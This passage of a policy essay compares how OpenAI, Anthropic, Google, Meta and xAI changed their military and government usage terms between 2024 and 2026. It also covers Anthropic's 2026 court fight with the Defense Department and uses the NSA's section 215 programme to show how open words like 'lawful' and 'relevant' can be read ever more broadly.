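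Evidence on human readers of these policies is thinner. *SpecEval* (2025) had three paid raters judge whether each of 60 responses complied with statements from the Model Spec. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was low, and the paper attributes this to the fact that most responses complied. For example, suppose two raters each flag five responses out of 100 but never the same ones. They agree on 90 responses, yet kappa is about zero, which reflects a real disagreement about what counts as a violation. On average, the AI judges agreed with the human raters at least as well as the humans agreed with one another.

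People can also disagree about whether a sentence is a rule at all. *BMMS* (2026) used a panel of language models to pick out statements in various policy documents that impose an obligation on an AI system. A human expert then checked 60 statements without knowing the panel's decisions, and found a binding obligation in 77 per cent of those the panel had kept and 37 per cent of those it had rejected. Companies' own specifications were particularly hard to classify because they often describe how the assistant behaves without phrasing this as a rule. These figures are limited evidence because they come from one expert and a small sample.

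### From disagreement to drift

None of these experiments reproduces a war, a chain of command or a large contract. They also record answers at one moment, whereas drift happens over time. None of them gave participants a series of cases in which each approval became the precedent for a slightly more harmful plan, which is how armed forces reason according to the ratchet argument.

The conditions missing from the experiments could push the results either way. A commander can end disagreement by imposing one reading. The Air Ministry imposed the narrowest interpretation of "military" in 1938 and the broadest in June 1940. A company lawyer with a large government contract at stake has a stronger motive than a first-year student to read a term generously, but may also have colleagues who check the work and a reputation to protect. The researchers who ran the Israeli experiment guessed that facts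 would matter more, and ideology less, in real decisions than they did on paper.

When readers disagree about a limit, someone who can choose among them can loosen it, even if no individual reader is biased. Suppose a commander needs one lawyer to approve a strike and may ask up to three. If each has a 52 per cent chance of approving, like the doves in the Israeli experiment, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.48³, or about 89 per cent. Lawyers in the same office would not be fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the commander would still have a better chance of approval by asking up to three than by asking only one.

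Language models make this kind of shopping around easy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, the kind of question that decides insurance claims. It answered yes without qualification, but answered no under other prompts.

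## AI companies' military and government terms compared, 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, several large American AI companies changed their terms in ways that allowed more work with armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI keeps a log of its changes and Anthropic keeps an archive of old versions, so anyone can compare much of the wording directly.

### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

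Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI rewrote the policy that day, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that it had removed the words "military and warfare". In the new policy, OpenAI told users not to "harm yourself or others", for instance by developing or using weapons.

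OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first explained the new wording by saying the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He called "Don't harm others" a principle that was "broad yet easily grasped", but declined to say whether the principle covered all military use. In a later message he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security uses "that align with our mission". The company was already working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. According to Verdict, OpenAI said the word "military" in the old policy meant it "was not clear" whether such work was allowed.

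OpenAI's DARPA work dated from 2023, when the ban was still in force, so OpenAI must either have read the ban narrowly or have gone ahead without settling what it meant. The narrow reading is defensible, since the ban concerned activities with a high risk of physical harm and fixing software bugs is not one. But it would mean that OpenAI had begun to interpret the ban a little before amending it. The Intercept also reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban at all.

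Suppose an army officer asks ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries for an artillery brigade. This looks like a military use under the old text. Under the new text, the officer is neither developing nor using a weapon, and whether a fuel schedule "harms others" depends on which later effects one counts. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom The Intercept consulted, thought the change left room for OpenAI to support military operations that did not involve developing weapons, narrowly defined.

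Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that the new policy stressed "flexibility and compliance with the law" when much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Her objection is fair for the change to "military and warfare", but less fair for weapons, which the new policy still barred even where they were lawful.

This was open amendment, because the wording changed on a public page, but it was not very open. A deletion is easy to miss in a general rewrite, and OpenAI's log recorded only that the policies were now "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance". *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a note for an archive that tracks companies' terms, described the new universal rules as the existing restrictions rephrased with added examples.

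### Exceptions for chosen governments

Anthropic kept its general prohibitions but allowed itself to vary them for some government customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, barred designing or producing weapons, and barred tracking people without their consent, including through "battlefield management applications". The company could agree different limits to fit a government customer's mission and legal powers if the restrictions and safeguards were adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to reduce the harms the policy addressed.

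*Expanding access to Claude for government* describes how Anthropic first used this power. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised them to. Anthropic's examples included work against human trafficking, spotting secret attempts at sabotage or political influence, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic's stated reason was that responsible use of AI could help elected governments serve their people and "promote peace and security". It said its other restrictions remained, including those on the design or use of weapons and on malicious cyber operations.

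The permission for foreign intelligence analysis is much wider than the examples. It covers warning of an invasion, but also working out where an enemy general sleeps. The ban on using weapons might stop an agency from passing the general's location to a bomber crew, but only if someone treats the analysis as part of the attack.

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had become more permissive. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the department that winter.

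The public page did not show this. Its sentence about tailoring restrictions is identical in the 2024 policy and the one that took effect in November 2026. The change is more accurately described as a government exception that widened in private than as interpretive drift, though it looks like drift to an outsider. Separate terms bound the department, and they differed from the exceptions Anthropic had described in 2024.

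Anthropic's limits may also have drifted somewhat. In 2024 the company said that its ban on "malicious cyber operations" would remain, but a lawyer could argue that a lawful attack by a military cyber unit is offensive without being malicious. The published texts don't show whether anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way.

Some government customers are subject to the same usage policy as other customers. The terms that Anthropic supplies through Carahsoft, a reseller to US agencies, require customers to follow the company's general usage policy and to answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

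Meta also allowed some military use without changing its published ban. Its policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited "military, warfare" and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, as could the private companies supporting them, including Lockheed Martin. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones.

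### Google withdraws its pledges

Google changed its terms the most clearly. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

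On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in a post explaining the revision that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

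Google openly amended a promise about its own conduct, which differs from a usage policy that binds customers. The old promise was also looser than it sounded, because a program that sorts drone footage has the principal purpose of finding things, even if an air force then bombs what it finds. Google deleted the words "principal purpose", but it could have kept them and still taken on a good deal of military work by reading them narrowly, as the Air Ministry read "military" broadly.

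### Changes presented as clarifications

In 2025 Anthropic rewrote its rule on police work. The 2024 policy had barred "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", except for back-office tasks and searches for missing persons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explained that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. It said the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

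The current rule forbids particular police uses, such as suggesting whom to arrest, tracking people without their consent, or doing anything that "violates or impairs" their liberties, whereas the 2024 text forbids all police uses except a short list. For example, a police force might want Claude to work out how many officers to post at each gate of a football stadium. The 2024 text forbids this because it is neither quite back-office work nor a search for a missing person. The current text appears to allow it, since nobody is being tracked or arrested.

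Anthropic may always have let police forces do this kind of thing. If so, its staff had been reading the ban more loosely than it was written, and the revision changed the wording to match an interpretation that had already drifted. If they had been applying the ban as written, the revision loosened it and the company misdescribed the change. Or Anthropic may read the new text more strictly than its wording suggests. When a company calls a change a clarification, it is making a claim about how it used to read the old wording, which outsiders usually can't check.

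The next revision mostly moved in the opposite direction on weapons. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, said that most of the changes were meant "to clarify existing rules" and that they drew on misuse the company had seen in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), a German guide for product teams, repeats Anthropic's point that the text mostly reflects what the company already enforced, but warns the teams that a client or their own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording against them.

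Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. It extends the 2024 text's ban on producing, modifying or designing weapons to testing them, mounting them on drones, and writing or running software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement".

Anthropic's weapons rule became looser in one respect. In 2024 the company barred all marketing and distribution of weapons, but its new policy bars only illegal sales and transfers, so a licensed dealer could presumably ask Claude to write a catalogue. The new policy also does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so an arms manufacturer can be a customer as long as it does not use Claude for the weapons themselves.

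### OpenAI's approval rule

The wording of OpenAI's policy also became stricter. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November 2026, extends this restriction to law enforcement and prohibits the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons, including conventional ones. An army officer planning fuel deliveries now needs OpenAI's approval, a requirement the January 2024 policy did not mention.

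The same page lets OpenAI grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions" to some of its restrictions, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it wants to do, what safeguards apply and what it has promised about compliance. An exception may come with written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

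OpenAI's reasons had also become more openly political. In 2024 the company had talked mainly about making a page easier to read. In February 2026 its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), about a Pentagon platform with three million users, said that the people defending the country should have "the best tools available". In July its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argued that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure, in ways that reinforced democratic accountability.

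The details are in OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, a separate document that the company incorporated into its usage policy in October 2026. The principles prohibit mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight. They do not ban offensive military operations, and targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though it needs closer scrutiny.

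The principles are more permissive on autonomous weapons than the company's statement in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which announced a contract for classified work, listed three "red lines", including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The principles reject systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but add that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Humans must instead make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and other constraints.

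An officer might send a group of drones to destroy any air-defence radar within a 20-kilometre square over the next two hours. Once launched, the drones would choose which radars to hit. Read literally, the February sentence forbids using OpenAI's technology to direct them. The principles might allow it, since a human has set the target type, the area and the time limit. The document says the principles reflect "an evolution in our approach".

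OpenAI's definition of surveillance is similarly open to interpretation. It rejects "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, among other abuses such as retaliating against people who exercise their rights. That wording arguably does not cover a very large programme that a legislature has authorised with some limits.

### The changes side by side

| Company | Old text | New text | Date | Kind of change | Who interprets |
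|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "military and warfare" | Bans harming others, including by developing or using weapons | January 2024 | Open amendment, not announced | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | General bans on surveillance and weapons | Chosen agencies may do foreign intelligence analysis | June 2024 | Government exception | Anthropic |
| Meta | Bans "military, warfare" uses of Llama | Ban stays, but US defence agencies and contractors are allowed | November 2024 | Government exception | Meta |
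| Google | Will not pursue weapons or some kinds of surveillance | Human oversight and respect for international law | February 2025 | Open amendment | Google |
| Anthropic | Bans police uses, with a short list of exceptions | Bans particular police uses | 2025 | Amendment described as clarification; may record earlier drift | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Bans developing or using weapons, with no separate rule on national security | National security uses need "review and approval" | By October 2025 | Open amendment that tightens the general rule and provides for exceptions | OpenAI |
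| Anthropic | Exception covers foreign intelligence analysis | Defense Department may also conduct offensive cyber operations | By January 2026 | Government exception, widened in private | Anthropic and the department, under contract |
| OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons | No use of force without "appropriate human judgment" | 2026 | Open amendment of a published commitment | OpenAI's review process |
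| Anthropic | Bans designing and producing weapons | Also bans testing them and writing targeting software | November 2026 | Open amendment, mostly tightening | Anthropic |

None of these is a clear case of interpretive drift, because companies that loosened a limit usually rewrote the text or wrote an exception. In Britain, officials kept the public rule but changed what it covered.

Between early 2024 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also made their bans on weapons work more detailed for ordinary customers while allowing more uses by selected state customers. A reader of the general prohibitions alone would conclude that both companies had become more cautious about war. The broader prohibitions make the exceptions more important, because nearly everything an armed force wants to do now falls under some ban that the company would have to lift.

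### Open words and who reads them

The companies have rewritten their rules around vaguer words. "Military" was fairly clear, since the customer either was an army or was not. "Harm" is much less clear, because people disagree about how remote a harm can be and still count, and about whether preventing a worse one cancels it out. "Appropriate" is even less clear, and OpenAI's principles use it for both the level of human authorisation and the quality of human judgment. Anthropic's test for a government contract is whether safeguards are "adequate to mitigate the potential harms". This resembles proportionality, because it weighs a benefit against a harm without giving a scale for comparing them.

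OpenAI and Anthropic each decide what the terms of their own policies mean, and neither policy gives a third party, such as a civilian whom a military customer is tracking, a way to challenge the decision.

OpenAI says in its principles that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors", and describes itself as unelected. Yet its usage policy makes every national security use subject to its own review and approval. These positions are compatible if OpenAI is only choosing its customers, as any seller may, and leaving the wider rules to legislatures. This distinction is harder to maintain when only a few companies make the best models, because refusing a customer then has an effect somewhat like regulation.

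Anthropic tailors its restrictions to a customer's "legal authorities", so the exception to them can grow when the state gives its own agencies wider powers. The state then controls every part of the test except the company's judgment about safeguards.

### What the published texts leave out

Comparing published texts is poor at detecting drift, where a company applies the same wording more loosely over time. If OpenAI's reviewers approved riskier military uses every month under the same sentence, the published policy would not change. Similarly, a historian who had only the British government's public statements would have found no change in bombing policy between 1938 and 1943. The finding that most of the known loosening came through open amendment may therefore partly reflect the kind of evidence available.

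Companies probably rewrite their policies, rather than reinterpret them, partly because rewriting is easy. OpenAI and Google both deleted words that they could have kept and read narrowly. A written change also gives a sales team something to show a cautious customer. But the DARPA project and the rule on police work both suggest that practice sometimes changed before the wording did.

The texts also do not show who has a separate contract or what it permits. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department became public in outline because the company sued and a judge described them. OpenAI has published parts of its February agreement, but its usage policy lists neither its partners nor the number of exceptions the company has granted or refused. An agency may also get a model through another company, so there can be two sets of terms between the developer and the state. Anthropic first offered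 Claude to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's software.

It is also hard to tell from a usage policy how readily a model will refuse a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a lawsuit by The Intercept for government records revealed that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the phrase was not in the signed contract. Both can be true, since the military may have asked for this in a draft and not got it. Two agencies under identical policies could still face very different limits if one agency's model declines to rank targets and the other's complies.

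Outside archives help track the companies' published terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), for example, stores dated snapshots of the policy with a digital fingerprint, so that someone could prove that a company had altered an old version. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how the companies interpret these terms.

OpenAI intends to build such a record for internal use. Its principles say that decisions about particular partnerships will become precedents, "like a common law system", and that this "case law" will make the principles clearer over time. OpenAI promises to share these precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations permit, whereas common law courts publish most of their judgments, hear both sides and can be overruled on appeal. If each approval becomes the basis for the next, the meaning of "appropriate human judgment" could change considerably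 without any change in wording that people outside OpenAI could see.

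## The "any lawful use" dispute: contracts and court records

Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Defense Department produced emails, memoranda and sworn statements within months, while historians of British bombing waited years for the equivalent files.

### The memorandum and the deadline

The department had used Claude since 2024 and accepted Anthropic's restrictions throughout. It granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those on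 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, extended the demand to every supplier. In a memorandum, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, had been exchanging emails and draft clauses since December. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if Anthropic was the wrong one. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

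Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using and the second that the department could not do without it.

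Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, that would cover a caterer that supplied an army base and used Claude to write its menus.

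### The reasons in Michael's memo

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. His reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Michael. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and aired the dispute in the press. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

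Michael later explained the "approval role". He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection, because an officer facing a swarm of incoming drones cannot wait for a supplier's approval. The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

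The operation was probably the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report on the appeal, says that an Anthropic executive had reportedly raised concerns about Claude's part in it with Palantir, a defence contractor. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to this use.

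Michael's memo called the use "clearly permitted" under the contract. The department therefore thought it knew what the terms meant, and feared that Anthropic might start to read them more strictly in the middle of a war. That would be interpretive drift in the opposite direction, with a supplier narrowing what its customer may do. A customer that depends on the product has good reason to worry about this.

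Other evidence suggests the department was less alarmed than the memo implied. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The judgment for Anthropic in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned review of one of the laws exclusively to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

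She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Talk of a designation began only after the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei published his refusal. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". She also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

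The designation before Lin rested on section 3252, a law on the department's national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as directed at covert acts, and held that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures, though the law required him to. For instance, the department could have ended its use of Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help.

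By then the government's lawyers had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. They had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

### The ruling for the government in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's archive page on the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the department obtained AI during a war.

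On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. It concerned section 4713 of a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. That section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its use.

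The majority gave those verbs their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, "manipulate" meant to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" meant to decline to allow. Neither meaning requires bad intent. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

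The majority wrote that Anthropic trains limits into Claude and that these limits had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Judge Lin's judgment describes one such case. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

The department used a different version, and Lin found that its usage terms were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not alter it or shut it down. The majority replied that the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

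Lin's findings are a good answer to Michael's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. They address the worry about new versions less well, although the department tests each version and decides whether to deploy it.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had later received the department's reasons, responded to them and lost.

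Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covered deceptive and subversive acts. She believed Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

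Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind count against the majority's dictionary reading. That reading is wide, but an argument about what Congress intended does not show that officials or judges once applied the law more narrowly, so it does not establish drift.

### How both rulings can stand

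| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Other measures reviewed | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Result | For Anthropic on almost all claims | For the government, 2 to 1 |

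The judges reviewed different government actions under different definitions. One law concerns adversaries who subvert systems, while the other covers anyone who manipulates a product, so the same conduct can fall under only the second. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, but the court held that they did not control the broader law.

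The free-speech findings are harder to reconcile. Considering the same few weeks, Lin concluded that the government had punished speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a disagreement over a contract term. Both findings can stand legally because Lin was also judging the two public announcements, which are full of complaints about Anthropic's rhetoric, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only a formal exclusion. But they can hardly both fully explain why the government acted. The timing better supports Lin's explanation, but the department had demanded the clause from Anthropic months before the public quarrel, which supports the majority's view that the clause mattered in itself.

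In practice, the result favours the government on military use, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems. Two weeks before the appeal ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was already close to completing the move for classified work.

Neither case is finished. The California court refused a seven-day pause of its final order, and a related appeal in the Ninth Circuit was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had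 not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The judges have not been asked who should set the limits on military AI. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the department could exclude Anthropic. No judge told the department to accept Anthropic's two restrictions or Anthropic to drop them.

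The Washington ruling still affects that question indirectly. A company that insists on a limit now risks losing the contract, and the government may also bar other contractors from using its product in their work for the department. This gives companies a reason to openly amend their terms to loosen them. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions before anyone threatened it with a designation.

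### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That is much weaker than the "red line" OpenAI announced alongside it, which ruled out directing autonomous weapons altogether. The contract's limit applies only where some other rule requires human control. The main such rule is department directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can rewrite. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban autonomous weapons.

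The first published version of the surveillance clause listed existing laws and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI and the department amended it in early March. The new text bars the department from "intentionally" using the system to carry out surveillance of Americans at home. This restriction also covers tracking people through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement before using the system.

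This amendment tightened a limit under public pressure, a few days after the department cut off Anthropic for insisting on a similar one. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get the amendment. But the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

OpenAI gave two more reasons for confidence. It said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the limits. It also kept control of its safety software and planned to involve employees with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor, and his company had lost the customer that day.

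Google's terms are known less directly. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose". By its account, the contract says the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is accurate, the "should not" wording is closer to a warning than to a limit Google can enforce.

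xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, according to the news site Axios, which mentioned no further limits. On the reported terms, then, xAI left everything to the law, Google added a statement of intent, and OpenAI added restrictions that mostly lead back to the law.

### What "lawful" covers and who decides

No single text defines "any lawful use," and the limits depend on the use. The law of war mainly governs a drone strike abroad, while the Constitution, surveillance statutes and presidential orders govern reading Americans' messages. Some uses have no specific rule, and a lawyer may conclude that they are lawful because nobody has prohibited them.

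Commercial location data show how such a gap arises. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies have since bought similar data from brokers without a warrant, arguing that the ruling does not cover purchases. A few analysts could follow some of the people in such a dataset, but a language model could combine it with social media posts, voter rolls and property records, and write a short profile of everyone who attended a protest. The clause permits this if each purchase and search is lawful.

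The agency's own lawyers decide first, but on difficult questions they may ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding and often keeps secret. If the company disagrees, it is in a weak position because it gave up its own limits in the contract and usually cannot see what the customer does.

Courts can review some of these decisions, but only if somebody sues and shows that the government's conduct affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their calls. Targeting decisions abroad get even less review. In 2010 a man sued over reports that his son, an American citizen in Yemen, was on a list of people to be killed. A federal judge dismissed the suit, partly on the ground that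 such decisions belonged to the political branches. Inspectors general and congressional committees can look at secret programmes, but unlike courts, they cannot overrule an agency's reading of the law.

An "any lawful use" clause therefore comes close to letting the agency judge for itself what is allowed in wartime targeting, and somewhat less so in domestic surveillance. The clause can also hide drift in what the agency considers lawful.

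OpenAI's attempt to hold its contract to the law as it stood at signing protects against a new statute or a rewritten directive, but much less against a new interpretation of the existing wording.

### The secret meaning of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI seek court orders for business records in terrorism investigations. From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". An ordinary reader might take this to mean records such as a suspect's phone bills.

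That same year the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to order phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The government argued that terrorists' calls were hidden among everyone else's, and that analysts could find the connections only if they had the whole collection. By this reasoning, all the records were relevant, including those of people with no link to terrorism.

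Analysts were allowed to start a search of the database only from a phone number they had reasonable grounds to suspect, but they could then follow its contacts, those contacts' contacts, and the next set of contacts after that. If every number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach 75 + 75² + 75³ numbers, or 427,575.

The secret court's judges renewed the orders every few months, hearing only from the government. They did not explain fully in writing why the law allowed the programme until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders. Some members of Congress knew of this interpretation of the law and objected, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining it to the public. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden could only warn that Americans would be angry when they learned how their government had interpreted the law.

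The leak also made an ordinary lawsuit possible. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of Verizon, the company named in the leaked order, so it could show that the government had collected its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided in May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges called the government's reading "unprecedented and unwarranted". They reasoned that the law required records to be relevant to a particular investigation, and that this requirement would limit nothing if all records counted as relevant because they might be useful one day.

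The government argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing the law. The judges answered that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many of its members, and the public, did not know about. Congress ended the bulk programme the following month but allowed six months for the change. A judge of the secret court let collection continue during that period, noting that the New York ruling did not bind him.

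Suppose the NSA had bought a language model in 2010 under an "any lawful use" clause and used it to search these records. The agency could have truthfully told the supplier that its lawyers and a federal court considered the programme lawful. Five years later, the supplier would have learned from a newspaper that an appeals court disagreed. Until then, the clause would not have restrained the agency's searches, even though the programme had more outside review than most military uses of AI would have.

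A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" would have worked better, because it does not depend on what "relevant" means, but it would not have settled the matter. Until 2016 the Defense Department's manual on intelligence treated electronic data as "collected" only once someone had processed them into intelligible form. A lawyer who thinks that storing everyone's phone records is not yet collection can also argue that it is not yet surveillance. A company's limit would have helped most if the company had known about the programme and had been willing to insist that its own interpretation applied.

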